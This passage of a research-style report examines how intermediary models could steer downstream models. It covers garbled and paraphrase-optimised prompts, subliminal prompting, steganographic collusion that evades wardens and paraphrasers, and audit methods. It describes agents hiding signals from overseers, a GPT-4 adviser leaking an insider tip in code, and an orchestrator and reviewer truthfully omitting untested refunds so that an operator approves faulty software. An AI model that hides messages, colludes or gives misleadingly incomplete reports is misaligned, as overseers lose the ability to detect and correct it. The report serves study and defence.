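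$$\rho(p) = B(p) - \mathbb{E}_{p' \sim \mathcal{R}(p)}\big[B(p')\big]$$

In the contract example, suppose the model flags 60% of the risky clauses when the prompt says "kindly review" and an average of 75% when it uses other polite wordings. "Kindly" then has a residual effect of −15 percentage points, which can occur even if nobody hid a message in the word.

Almost every prompt has some residual effect, usually a harmless one. Deng and colleagues tried three hand-written prompts with similar meanings for changing the sentiment of reviews. The quality scores averaged 53.4 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 7.9. An unlucky choice of wording lowers the quality but doesn't favour anyone. Wording becomes a concern when it consistently pushes answers towards an outcome the operator hasn't approved, such as flagging fewer clauses or recommending one airline.

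### Garbled prompts

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) found in *Prompts have evil twins* that an unreadable prompt can elicit nearly the same behaviour from a model as a natural one. They sampled 100 replies to an ordinary prompt $p^*$ from an open model, Vicuna 7B, then searched for another prompt $p$ that made those replies as likely as possible. The search uses the model's weights to estimate which token swaps would help, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats.

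They measured the match with KL divergence, applied here to the replies that two prompts produce:

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\big]$$

Here $d$ is a reply, and the divergence is zero only if both prompts give every reply the same probability. For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a garbled string ending roughly in "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, guessing the prompt from the same replies, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a divergence of 16.3. A typical reply to the original prompt was therefore about 80 times less likely under the garbled prompt than under the original, and about 12 million times less likely under the readable one. Small differences at each token multiply over a whole reply, so the readable question could still get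 a good answer.

When the search started from GPT-4's guess, it improved on that guess for 92% of prompts. A penalty for unnatural text made the results more readable, but the version without the penalty gave the closer match 70% of the time.

The strange tokens in garbled prompts seem to matter, not just the few recognisable words, such as "stars". Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing single tokens with a placeholder for an unknown word. The replacements usually changed the model's behaviour more in garbled prompts than in natural ones.

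Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, got more mixed results by trying 10,000 common tokens as replacements instead of one placeholder. They checked whether the model's continuation stayed exactly the same. They could shorten 73% of the garbled prompts, and 76% of the remaining tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The last token was almost impossible to replace. Results were similar for natural prompts, where on average 61% of the tokens could be removed. Garbled prompts may therefore be an extreme case of how these models process ordinary text.

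Deng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to generate prompts, and the results were garbled. One prompt for changing a review's sentiment was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". They also trained a version restricted to fluent text. This lowered the prompts' perplexity, a measure of how improbable each token is under a language model, from about 254,000 to 82. But the score for preserving the review's content also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4.

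Some garbled prompts also work on models that were not used to find them. Deng and colleagues moved prompts between RoBERTa and GPT-2, two quite different kinds of language model, and the prompts often kept much of their performance. These prompts transferred better from small models to large ones, while Melamed and colleagues found the reverse in another model family. A GPT-4 judge gave prompts found on Vicuna its top rating 75 times out of 100 when they were run on Gemini Pro, but only 36 times on Claude 3 Haiku. The search for these prompts started from GPT-4's readable guesses, so meaningful words left over from those guesses may explain part of the transfer.

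People can at least easily see that garbled prompts are strange. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) also found that simple classifiers could recognise them from a model's internal activity.

### Ordinary sentences that steer current models

Fluent text can have strong effects too. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, put irrelevant text in front of a question and varied the text's details. In one experiment, the text was a 20-sentence story about a walk in the woods, with ten possible paraphrases of each sentence. The question was whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones.

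They ran 12,000 random combinations of paraphrases and measured the log-odds of the answer, $\ell = \log\big(P(\text{yes})/P(\text{no})\big)$. They then fitted a simple sum,

$$\hat{\ell}(s) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \beta_i(s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the paraphrase used for sentence $i$, $\beta_i(s_i)$ is its estimated effect, and $L$ is the number of sentences. Across models and questions, the sum typically explained about 75% of the variation between prompts. To steer a model, they combined paraphrases whose effects pointed the same way. In a six-sentence version of the story, this raised Qwen3-8B's probability of answering "yes" from 6% to 99.93%, though the story still described the same walk.

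Harmless sensitivity to wording can become strong steering if something selects the wording for its effect, because small effects add up across sentences. Suppose the effects of a sentence's ten paraphrases follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Choosing paraphrases at random for 20 sentences gives a total effect with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ units. The best of ten paraphrases is on average about 1.54 units above the mean, so choosing the best every time gives a total of about 31 units, nearly seven times the random variation. Choosing the worst every time gives about −31 units. In the experiments on models that answered without reasoning first, the gap between the two extremes averaged about ten times the random variation.

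The method also worked on recent commercial models that reason before answering.

| Model | Irrelevant text that varied | Answer measured | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | List of animals | Yes, it is conscious | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | List of animals | Prefers 5 to 7 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typos in the story | Yes, one harm is right | 31% | 87% |
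| GPT-5.6 Sol | List of essay themes | No, one harm is not right | 8% | 76% |

These questions have no agreed answer, and the models had to reply with a single word or digit. Boix-Adsera and Tessler also focused their tests of commercial models on cases where the answer was not already nearly fixed. A tax calculation would probably be harder to shift this way, but a recommendation between two similar cameras might be just as easy.

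The animal lists don't quite fit the definition of a residual effect, because a faithful rewording would keep the same animals. Their influence comes from irrelevant content, so an investigator would have to delete the list to remove the influence. The associations between the animals and the models' answers may not be arbitrary. The list that made Claude say it was conscious included a chimpanzee, a whale and a dolphin, while a list of wasps, rats and vipers made a Qwen model approve of the harm. Boix-Adsera and Tessler suggest that many models may share such weak associations. Most prompts optimized for one model pushed other models in the same direction, most clearly when the prompts were animal lists and less consistently when they were paraphrases.

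Transfer between models is therefore weak evidence that a prompt works through its meaning. For example, the tax advisor that helped both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.2 could still have relied partly on a quirk the two models share.

### Numbers that shift a stated preference

*Subliminal prompting* means putting something apparently unrelated in a prompt to shift a model's stated preference. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* reported that the number 087 could make a model favour owls. It proposes that the two are *entangled*, so that making either a more likely output also makes the other more likely.

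*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, September 2026) tested this explanation with 18 animals and 1,110 numbers on the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. One prompt told the model that it loved a certain number and then asked for its favourite animal. The reverse test told the model that it loved an animal and measured how likely each number became. Neither test changed the model's weights.

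If the link is real, the numbers that make the model favour owls should also become more likely when the model is told to love owls. The average correlation between the two directions was 0.109 in the smaller model and 0.085 in the larger. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them could be chance.

Entanglement suggests a way to predict these links. A model has a fixed list of numbers, called an output vector, for each token it can write. If the vectors for "owl" and "087" point in similar directions, raising the score of one should tend to raise the other. The average correlation between this similarity and how strongly a number favoured an animal was 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter model, where it was lower for 14 of the 18 animals. Even the higher figure accounts for less than 4% of the variation, so checking prompts by comparing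 output vectors would miss most of the effect, especially in the larger model.

Velmurugan also copied the model's temporary internal state from one number prompt into another, at the point where the model was about to answer. Halfway through the larger model's layers, the copied state already largely determined the answer, with a coefficient of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means complete control. In the smaller model the coefficient was 0.04. The number's influence reached the answer point at a relatively earlier layer in the larger model, which the fixed output vectors could not have shown.

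The way models split text into tokens can also create a false result. Llama treats a number of up to three digits as one token, but Qwen splits it into digits. Velmurugan did not find the positive link when scoring whole three-digit numbers in two small Qwen models, where the correlations were about −0.05. Combining numbers of different lengths and averaging the scores per token produced positive correlations of 0.097 and 0.233, but these came from differences between short and long numbers and disappeared after controlling for length. Anyone comparing an intermediary's effects across models could make a similar mistake.

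This method is a conspicuous way to steer a product, since any reader would wonder why a system prompt declares a love of 087. But the effect may not depend only on the exact token. *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, a student poster by Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, reports that a chosen number raised the probability of one animal from 1% to 93%. The probability still reached 75% when the number was written in Roman numerals and 34% when it was written in Thai numerals. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that rewriting a number may not fully remove its influence.

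### How subliminal learning differs

Subliminal prompting is easily confused with *subliminal learning*, which changes a model's weights. In the basic experiment, described by Anthropic, a teacher model with a preference for some animal writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out any explicit reference to the animal and use the remaining data to fine-tune a student, which starts as the same model without the preference. The student then favors the animal more than it did before, even with no numbers in its prompt. Such demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of training examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), while subliminal prompting needs only one prompt.

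Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. Bau Lab suggested that entangled tokens cause it. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* attributes it to a few places where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student learns a direction in the model's internal activity that produces the teacher's behaviour.

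Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust. LoRA is a common way of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing.

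The prompting results don't settle this dispute. Velmurugan compared three measurements from the prompting experiments with published results for student models trained on 16 animals, and none reliably predicted which preferences the students picked up.

An intermediary cannot cause subliminal learning in a downstream model whose weights stay fixed. The risk could arise if an operator later fine-tuned a closely related model on the intermediary's texts. DynaFlow's orchestrator, for example, learns to plan by imitating a teacher's plans, and it might also pick up other traits from the teacher.

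### Whether trained intermediaries would find such prompts

The usual reward gives an intermediary no reason to prefer readable text, and several systems train without the KL penalty that would keep it close to its original writing. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain garbled prompts in a similar way. A search for the question $q$ that makes an answer $a$ most likely minimises only the first term of

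$$-\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(q)$$

The second term penalises questions that a language model scores as unnatural. On a small Llama model, leaving this term out produced gibberish. Starting the search from a fluent question made the results of all three existing methods more natural, but only the method that also included the second term produced questions nearly as natural as human ones.

An intermediary has less freedom than these searches, which can put any token anywhere. It learns only from texts it writes, and a fluent model almost never writes gibberish. A specific five-token prompt with a perplexity of 254,000 has a probability of about one in $10^{27}$ under the model used to measure it, and Singhal and colleagues sampled only 12,800 prompts in an entire training run. Training could still reach gibberish in small steps, but the half-garbled texts along the way would also have to score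 higher.

The published prompts are consistent with this. The examples from RLPE and from Kong and colleagues' rewriter are readable. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained models to write prompts that provoke unwanted behaviour. These prompts stayed readable even while succeeding on every request in one set of harmful tasks. The training included DPO, a method that discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, so the result is weak evidence about training without such a restraint. The writer that Deng and colleagues trained did produce gibberish, but it was a small addition to an old model, and its prompts were limited to five tokens. Current intermediaries therefore seem unlikely to drift into obvious gibberish, at least in short training runs.

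Drift towards fluent wording with a residual effect is more plausible, because the intermediary already writes fluently and only has to favour some phrases over others. GRPO credits every token of a successful text, so over many texts it tends to favour words that accompany high scores. This is a crude version of the sum that Boix-Adsera and Tessler fitted. They used between 2,500 and 12,000 random prompts to steer the commercial models, and RLPE samples more prompts than that in one training run.

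Their task was easier, however, because they kept the question fixed and used the same few phrases again and again. Suppose a phrase appears in a tenth of an intermediary's texts and raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 52.5%. With one answer per text, it would take about 18,000 texts to distinguish that effect from chance. If the phrase appeared in half the texts, about 6,400 would do. Training doesn't wait for statistical certainty, but with fewer texts, luck would largely decide which phrases it favoured. (RLPE scored each prompt on ten questions, which makes its scores less noisy.)

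Residual effects are therefore most likely to build up in stock phrases that an intermediary uses in nearly every text. The "Advanced Reasoning Engine" opening in RLPE's public prompt is a plausible candidate, and it resembles the "logic engine" phrase that survived sanitising in Biddulph and Carroll's experiment. The RLPE opening may raise accuracy through its wording, through its meaning, or not at all. Finding out would require testing reworded versions.

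The reward largely determines the direction of these effects. Training for correct tax returns would favour phrases that make returns more accurate. They might also affect which software the model recommends, but those side effects would mostly cancel out unless they were tied to accuracy. If a camera shop rewarded its advisor for sales, training would instead favour phrases that make the downstream model push harder for a purchase, and each sentence could still read like ordinary product advice.

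## Whether an intermediary and a downstream model can share a secret code

*Steganography* means hiding a message so that an observer does not notice it, and it needs a receiver who can extract the message. A stock phrase that makes a shop's model push harder for a sale is not steganography, because it works without anyone decoding it.

The standard illustration is the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter between them and will step in at the first sign of a secret. An encrypted letter would obviously be hiding something, so the sender has to write an ordinary-looking letter that also tells the receiver when to run. In a system where one model writes prompts for another, the intermediary would be the sender, the downstream model would be the receiver, and the operator or the software that checks the prompts would be the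 warden.

### Measuring concealment

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's job as a statistical test. The warden knows how the whole scheme works except for a secret key that the sender and receiver share. If $P_C$ is the probability distribution of ordinary text and $P_S$ is that of text with a hidden message, the measure of concealment is

$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_{c} P_C(c)\,\log_2 \frac{P_C(c)}{P_S(c)}$$

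This is the KL divergence again, now measured in bits. When it is zero, the two kinds of text are indistinguishable and the warden can only guess. If the divergence is $\varepsilon$ and the warden never accuses an innocent sender, the warden misses a hidden message with probability at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$. For example, with a divergence of 0.1 bits, the warden misses at least 93% of hidden messages.

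Hidden signals are easier to detect when an intermediary sends them repeatedly. If it hides something in every one of $n$ independent prompts, the best test's chance of missing this falls roughly as $2^{-n\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the relative entropy, in bits, between ordinary prompts and those carrying a signal. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the chance is about one in a thousand after 100 prompts. An intermediary that writes a new prompt for each query produces far more than that, so constant signalling should eventually be detectable, provided the operator knows what ordinary prompts look like.

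Classical measures of steganography need a known distribution of innocent text, which operators usually don't have. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that it is not feasible to obtain one for a language model's reasoning. For an intermediary, the obvious baseline is the text the model produced before training. But useful training can also change the text a great deal, as it did for Asawa and colleagues' software advisor.

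Anwar and colleagues propose measuring the *steganographic gap*, which compares how useful a text is to agents that can decode it and to agents that can't. An operator could approximate this by giving the same advice to several downstream models and comparing how much it helps each one. A difference would not prove that a code exists, because advice that relies on one model's quirks would also help that model more than the others.

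### A receiver that never agreed to a code

Agents *collude* when they coordinate in ways that depart from the rules their system's designer intended. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) calls collusion secret when the agents use steganography to make their communication look innocent. The agents must agree on a set of possible messages, a way to encode them in text and a way to decode them, all without discussing it where they are monitored. Prisoners whose notes pass through a warden could have agreed on this before their arrest, but a downstream model with fixed weights has made no such agreement with the intermediary and often predates it.

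An intermediary can still steer such a model by learning which wording changes its behaviour. Steganographic control in the strict sense requires a receiver that decodes a message, and this model doesn't decode one. "Kindly" in the contract example could be called a code word, since the model's behaviour reveals something about which word it received. But the intermediary can only use effects that its words already have on that model, whereas a real code can carry any information, such as a customer's bank balance.

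The usual reward also gives an intermediary little reason to develop a code. Motwani and colleagues write an agent's objective as $J = g + h$, where $g$ is success at the main goal and $h$ covers conditions such as not breaking the rules. Suppose open and secret collusion raise $g$ equally, but the monitor catches only open collusion and punishes it by lowering $h$. Secret collusion then scores higher than both open collusion and honest work. Without the penalty, open and secret collusion score the same, and open collusion is much easier to learn. Most intermediaries train on rewards that don't depend directly on their text, so a plain instruction would be enough. A penalty for certain kinds of text, like the one Macina and colleagues added to stop their tutors from giving away answers, would create pressure to hide. Their results don't suggest that the tutors began to use a code, but operators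 who add such penalties should watch for one.

The two models could still share a code if both come from the same original model, if someone trains them together, or if the downstream model works out the code from context.

### Two copies of one model

Copies of a model tend to make the same choices, so they might be able to share a code without first agreeing on one. Motwani and colleagues asked separate copies to pick a scheme for encoding and decoding messages without consulting each other. Two copies of GPT-4 picked the same simple scheme about 56% of the time and the same complex one 16% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 12% and 6%. However, a warden with access to a third copy could guess the code too, so it would not be very secret.

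More recent models can do better. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, September 2026) tested seven models on a guessing game. A sender saw two words, learned which one was the target and wrote a description of each. A separate copy of the same model, the receiver, read the descriptions and had to name the target. Neither copy had been trained for the game or given a suggested code. Each of the 300 word pairs counted as a success only if the receiver was right twice, once with each word as the target, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

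In one version the sender could signal openly, and most models stated which word was the target. In the other, the sender had to hide the signal from an uninformed reader, and GPT-4o mini checked the descriptions for obvious giveaways.

| Model | Success with open signals | Success with hidden signals that passed inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 64.0% |
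| gpt-oss-120b | 96.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.7% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.7% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.0% | 4.7% |

Scores can fall below chance because a receiver that always names the first word never succeeds twice. Exceeding the length limit before finishing also counted as a failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro often ran over the limit because it kept revising its plan for hiding the signal.

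Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is striking, but the inspector was a small, older model looking only for obvious signals, and Shirnin and Kudelya concede that some of the signals it let through could reasonably count as explicit. More importantly, the receiver had been told that there was a signal to find. A downstream model giving tax advice has no such instruction, and these results don't show that it would look for a signal without one.

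The experiment also offers some evidence on whether a common origin matters. When three of the models exchanged hidden signals with one another on 30 word pairs, they succeeded 40% to 83% of the time, compared with 100% when each model signaled to a copy of itself. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose only word pairs on which each model had already succeeded with its own copy. Over the full set, gpt-oss-120b succeeded with itself only 38.7% of the time, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro read its signals on 83% of the chosen pairs. The capability of the model reading the signals may matter as much as whether it is related to the sender.

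Other recent work is less alarming. In November 2026, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues) tested independently developed agents on very simple coordination problems. Frontier models still struggled, largely because they understood the problem poorly and reasoned weakly about their partner's beliefs.

Few intermediaries share an origin with their downstream model. In RLPE, for example, the two come from different companies. Kimi K2.5 comes closest to the setup in the guessing game because its frozen subagents are earlier copies of its orchestrator, though further training has made the orchestrator different from those copies.

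### Training both models together

Joint training can create a code between two models. Motwani and colleagues had one copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo communicate one of five colours to another copy using only a list of seven people's names. Both models saw a running record of attempts and rewards. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the best records and repeated the process. After two rounds, the pair could communicate three of the colours reliably. The sender used the same name for the other two, so the receiver always got one of them wrong. No one was watching for hidden messages, so the experiment didn't test whether the pair could hide the code they had learned.

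In another of their experiments, two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on the same biased hiring records, each read a different part of two job applications and had to agree on a candidate. In the records, every applicant from one university had received the same decision, but only the first model was given the current applicants' universities. With no overseer, it passed this information on indirectly. When an overseer penalised any mention of universities or companies, the models changed their wording to avoid the penalty. But neither these models nor GPT-4 learned to send the single bit they needed without the overseer detecting it.

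In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024), Mathew, Matthews and colleagues produced steganographic collusion in two ways, according to *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026). One used reinforcement learning to change a model's weights, and the other worked through the prompt alone. The team also tested countermeasures. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) concludes from the team's results that collusion can emerge from a badly specified reward without anyone asking for it, and that it can survive paraphrasing, so an operator can't rely on a paraphraser alone.

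By definition, nobody trains the downstream model in the systems discussed here, which rules out the most direct version of this route. But an operator could unintentionally reopen it by collecting the exchanges that earned the highest rewards and later fine-tuning the downstream model on them. This would be a slower version of what Motwani and colleagues did with the colours. A downstream model could also learn something about the intermediary's habits without any change to its weights if its prompt includes a record of past advice and results.

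An attacker who tampers with both models can plant a shared code in them rather than wait for one to emerge. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes two backdoored agents that use hidden messages on a shared board to coordinate in deceiving a user. Backdooring a closed downstream model would require access to its maker's training process. It would be easier to backdoor an open model that the operator downloaded from an unofficial source.

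### Working out a code from context

A fixed model can follow a code if its prompt supplies enough clues. In a case study by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 played a financial adviser with inside information that it had to keep secret. It refused to share the information until its prompt included news headlines that could serve as a codebook and said that only the model and the user could see them. It then passed on an investment tip in code. When the prompt said that an overseer could see everything too, it kept the secret.

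In another version, GPT-4 had no codebook but was allowed to chat about a harmless subject that the overseer ignored. It included the tip in this small talk, and a second copy, told that it was a decoder, correctly guessed the company and that trouble was coming. These were individual conversations, so they don't show how often this would happen.

Tailor and colleagues tested newer models on a much larger scale in October 2026. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 an everyday question, a short secret phrase and one of six rules for hiding the phrase in the answer. The same model, given the rule but not the phrase, then tried to recover the phrase from the text. Across 2,400 texts per model, Gemini recovered the phrase 89% of the time, Claude 59% and GPT 53%.

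The rules often left open how the hidden phrase should appear in the text, and Gemini frequently used patterns that no one had specified. On 158 texts with one such pattern, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. Gemini may have done better partly because it was reading its own kind of text, but it also recovered at least four of the five phrases that GPT had written. Knowing the general rule was not enough for Claude and GPT. On a related set of 72 texts, explaining exactly how to extract the hidden symbols raised Claude's score from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30.

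To give such directions, an intermediary would have to put them in its own text. A sentence telling the downstream model how to decode the rest of the prompt is an ordinary covert instruction, which an operator could find by reading the prompt. The intermediary could give subtler hints, but these results suggest that many models would miss them.

Even a receiver that recovers a hidden phrase may not be reading the text closely. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden phrase in 58 texts, Gemini returned the original phrase 44 times and the altered one four times. When they replaced the whole phrase, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini was evidently decoding the texts, but it probably also filled in the most likely phrase. Small edits may therefore do little damage to a code that carries familiar phrases.

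Although the researchers knew every secret phrase and every rule, they could not establish where in the text the phrase was in 946 of the 4,821 successful recoveries, about a fifth. Their checks also found 168 texts that contained the phrase although the receiver had missed it. An operator who tests for hidden messages by asking one model to decode them could miss some in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that current models find it hard to do demanding work and hide a message at the same time. *NEST* (2026) tested whether frontier models could conceal their reasoning inside innocent-looking text. They could hide a signal they had already calculated, but every model failed on every type of task when it had to reason and hide the reasoning together. An intermediary may have similar difficulty writing useful advice while hiding a message in it, though hiding a single on/off signal would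 be much less demanding.

### What survives a paraphraser

Suppose a piece of advice contains 20 places where two wordings are equally natural. If sender and receiver have agreed what each choice means, each choice carries one bit, so the text can carry 20 bits, enough to distinguish $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ messages. If the choices also look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, Cachin's measure is zero and no statistical test will detect the code. An operator can still try to break any code in the wording by having another model paraphrase the intermediary's text.

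Now suppose a paraphraser redraws a random half of the choices. Each choice has a one-in-two chance of being redrawn, and a coin toss then decides its wording. A redrawn choice keeps its old wording half the time, so the probability that any given choice arrives unchanged is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

The receiver's remaining uncertainty about each choice, measured as entropy, is

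$$H\!\left(\tfrac14\right) = \tfrac14 \log_2 4 + \tfrac34 \log_2 \tfrac43 \approx 0.500 + 0.311 = 0.811 \text{ bits}$$

Each choice therefore carries $1 - 0.811 \approx 0.19$ bits, and all 20 together carry about 3.8 bits, enough to distinguish roughly 14 messages. Capacity falls by far more than half because the receiver can't tell which choices the paraphraser redrew. If the receiver could tell, 10 bits would survive on average.

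A harmful switch needs only one bit, so it can survive even when the paraphraser cuts the number of possible messages from a million to 14. Suppose the code uses all 20 choices to repeat a single yes or no, and the receiver takes the majority answer, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Despite the paraphraser, the receiver gets the right answer about 99% of the time. If the switch is on for only one query in 10,000, it conveys an average of about 0.0015 bits per query. An operator would therefore have to destroy almost all of the code's capacity to make it safe.

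A downstream model without the code or a backdoor will not respond to a pattern of word choices as a command, even if the pattern appears reliably. If the intermediary always used the same pattern for "yes", an operator who compared enough texts might notice it. To change the pattern each time, both models would need the same key.

A paraphraser that redraws all 20 choices leaves no information in them, but it has to keep the meaning, which can also carry a message. Motwani and colleagues prove that even under ideal paraphrasing, the upper limit on hidden capacity is the *semantic entropy* of the text, the amount of choice the sender has over what to say. For example, if an advisor can mention any three of ten equally relevant facts, its choice among the 120 possible selections can carry about 6.9 bits. A faithful paraphraser will keep the same three facts, which preserves all 6.9 bits, but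 one that changes the facts could make the advice useless.

Censors in the Second World War faced a version of the same problem. One changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the reply asked whether father was dead or deceased, suggesting that the original wording was a code.

### Collusion through true statements

Models can also mislead an operator together without a secret code. Suppose an orchestrator has one worker write payment software and another review it. The reviewer reports that all 40 tests pass, which is true, but leaves out that none of them covers refunds. The orchestrator has seen the list of tests and could point this out. Instead it tells the operator, also truthfully, that an independent review found no failures, and the operator approves the software.

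This could happen without any agreement. The reviewer's original training may have favoured reports that people like, and the orchestrator may receive its reward when the operator approves the work. The operator ends up with the same faulty software whether or not two models that leave the gap unreported for separate reasons count as coordinating. If the orchestrator had no information about the gap, the reviewer would have misled it, as in the earlier case of the airline advisor that left out the refund policy.

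Anyone with the key to a steganographic scheme can recover the harmful content from the text, but here the text doesn't contain it. Paraphrasing the report therefore wouldn't remove the harm, and a collusion detector that looks for odd patterns in the wording would find an ordinary review. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues similarly argue that, in systems of agents generally, coordination can be indistinguishable from harmless interaction even to someone who sees every message.

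*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and counts collusion between agents among the severely under-studied threats. But the operator in the payment example doesn't need a theory of collusion to find the problem, because reading the list of tests or trying to refund a payment would reveal it.

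## Testing whether a prompt does only what it says

Trying to refund a payment tests a system's final product. An auditor who has a copy of the intermediary's text and can run the downstream model can also test the text itself, by running the model with and without the text, deleting one part at a time, replacing the text with paraphrases, or giving it to a different downstream model. These tests don't require access to the intermediary, but customers of Sakana's Ultra couldn't run them because they never see the text.

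### With and without the text

Suppose a camera shop suspects that its advisor favours a particular camera. The auditor picks one piece of advice and has the downstream model answer the customer's question 200 times without it and 200 times with it. The model recommends the camera in 10% of answers without the advice and in 45% with it. (These numbers are invented.)

The advice has a large effect, but not necessarily an improper one. It might mention that the customer wants something light, and this may be the lightest camera in the shop. Removing the advice also removes that fact, so the auditor should also try a short note that gives the same facts neutrally. Asawa and colleagues made a similar comparison in their software experiment. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to be more efficient had no significant effect on the number of steps it took, but their trained advisor cut the number by about a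 quarter, so the advice must have done more than ask for efficiency.

This test can miss an omission, such as the airline advisor's failure to mention refunds. The downstream model lacks the refund policy with or without the advice, so its answers may hardly differ. The auditor would also have to run the model with the full policy.

### Deleting one part at a time

If the advice has an effect, deleting its sentences one by one may show where the effect comes from. Suppose the camera's share falls from 45% to 15% without one particular sentence and barely changes without any other. That sentence deserves a close look. Researchers call this *leave-one-out attribution*. It is a coarser version of the token replacements that Melamed and colleagues tried on garbled prompts. If the auditor can see the model's probabilities, the influence of part $X$ on answer $Y$ is

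$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

where $C$ is everything the model reads and $C \setminus X$ is the same text without $X$. A fall from 0.45 to 0.15 gives $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. A negative value means that the part makes the answer less likely, which matters if the auditor suspects that the advice suppresses something. One method in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative values to zero, because it looks only for passages that support an answer. An auditor should keep them.

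*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses leave-one-out attribution to protect AI agents from prompt injection. When an agent is about to do something risky, such as send a message, CausalArmor measures how much the user's request and each piece of outside text contributed to that choice. If a piece of outside text contributed more than the request did, another model strips the instructions from it and the agent decides again. On a benchmark where the attacker adapts to the conversation, this cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

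When an agent reads a web page, strong influence from the page's text is a warning sign, because a web page shouldn't decide where the agent sends messages. An advisor's text, however, is meant to have a strong influence. The deletion test can identify an influential sentence, but a person still has to judge whether that sentence is proper.

Deletion also fails when either of two sentences is enough on its own to produce the 45% rate. Deleting just one changes nothing, so both look harmless. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) pairs deletion with a method that adds parts one at a time, which would detect the effect because the rate would jump when the first of the two sentences was added.

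Small effects spread over many sentences are harder to find, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might split their influence this way. Suppose 20 sentences contribute equally to the 35-point effect, much as in the story that Boix-Adsera and Tessler assembled from paraphrases. Deleting one sentence would then lower the rate by only 1.75 points. For that drop to be twice the standard error (the typical size of a chance error), the auditor would need about 6,500 runs for each version of the text, or more than 130,000 in total.

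Makers of closed models often don't reveal probabilities, so Kim and colleagues calculated the influence on a smaller open model instead. Substitutes with more than 12 billion parameters worked almost perfectly. That makes sense for injected commands, which mean the same thing to both models, but an effect of exact wording might exist only in the original model. The auditor would then have to run the original model many times. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) estimates the effects of all the deletions at once from fewer runs.

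### Replacing the text with paraphrases

The paraphrase test separates what a text means from how it puts it. Operators can also paraphrase every text as a defence against secret codes, but here the aim is to measure the wording's effect. The auditor first chooses a behaviour and a way to score it. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ recommends the camera and 0 if it doesn't. The auditor then collects several paraphrases from an independent writer, checks that each keeps the plain meaning, and runs the downstream model with them. These runs give an estimate of the residual effect of the original text $p$ on $f$:

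$$\rho_f(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(y_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(y'_j)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the answers the model gives with the original text, and $y'_1, \dots, y'_m$ are its answers with the paraphrases.

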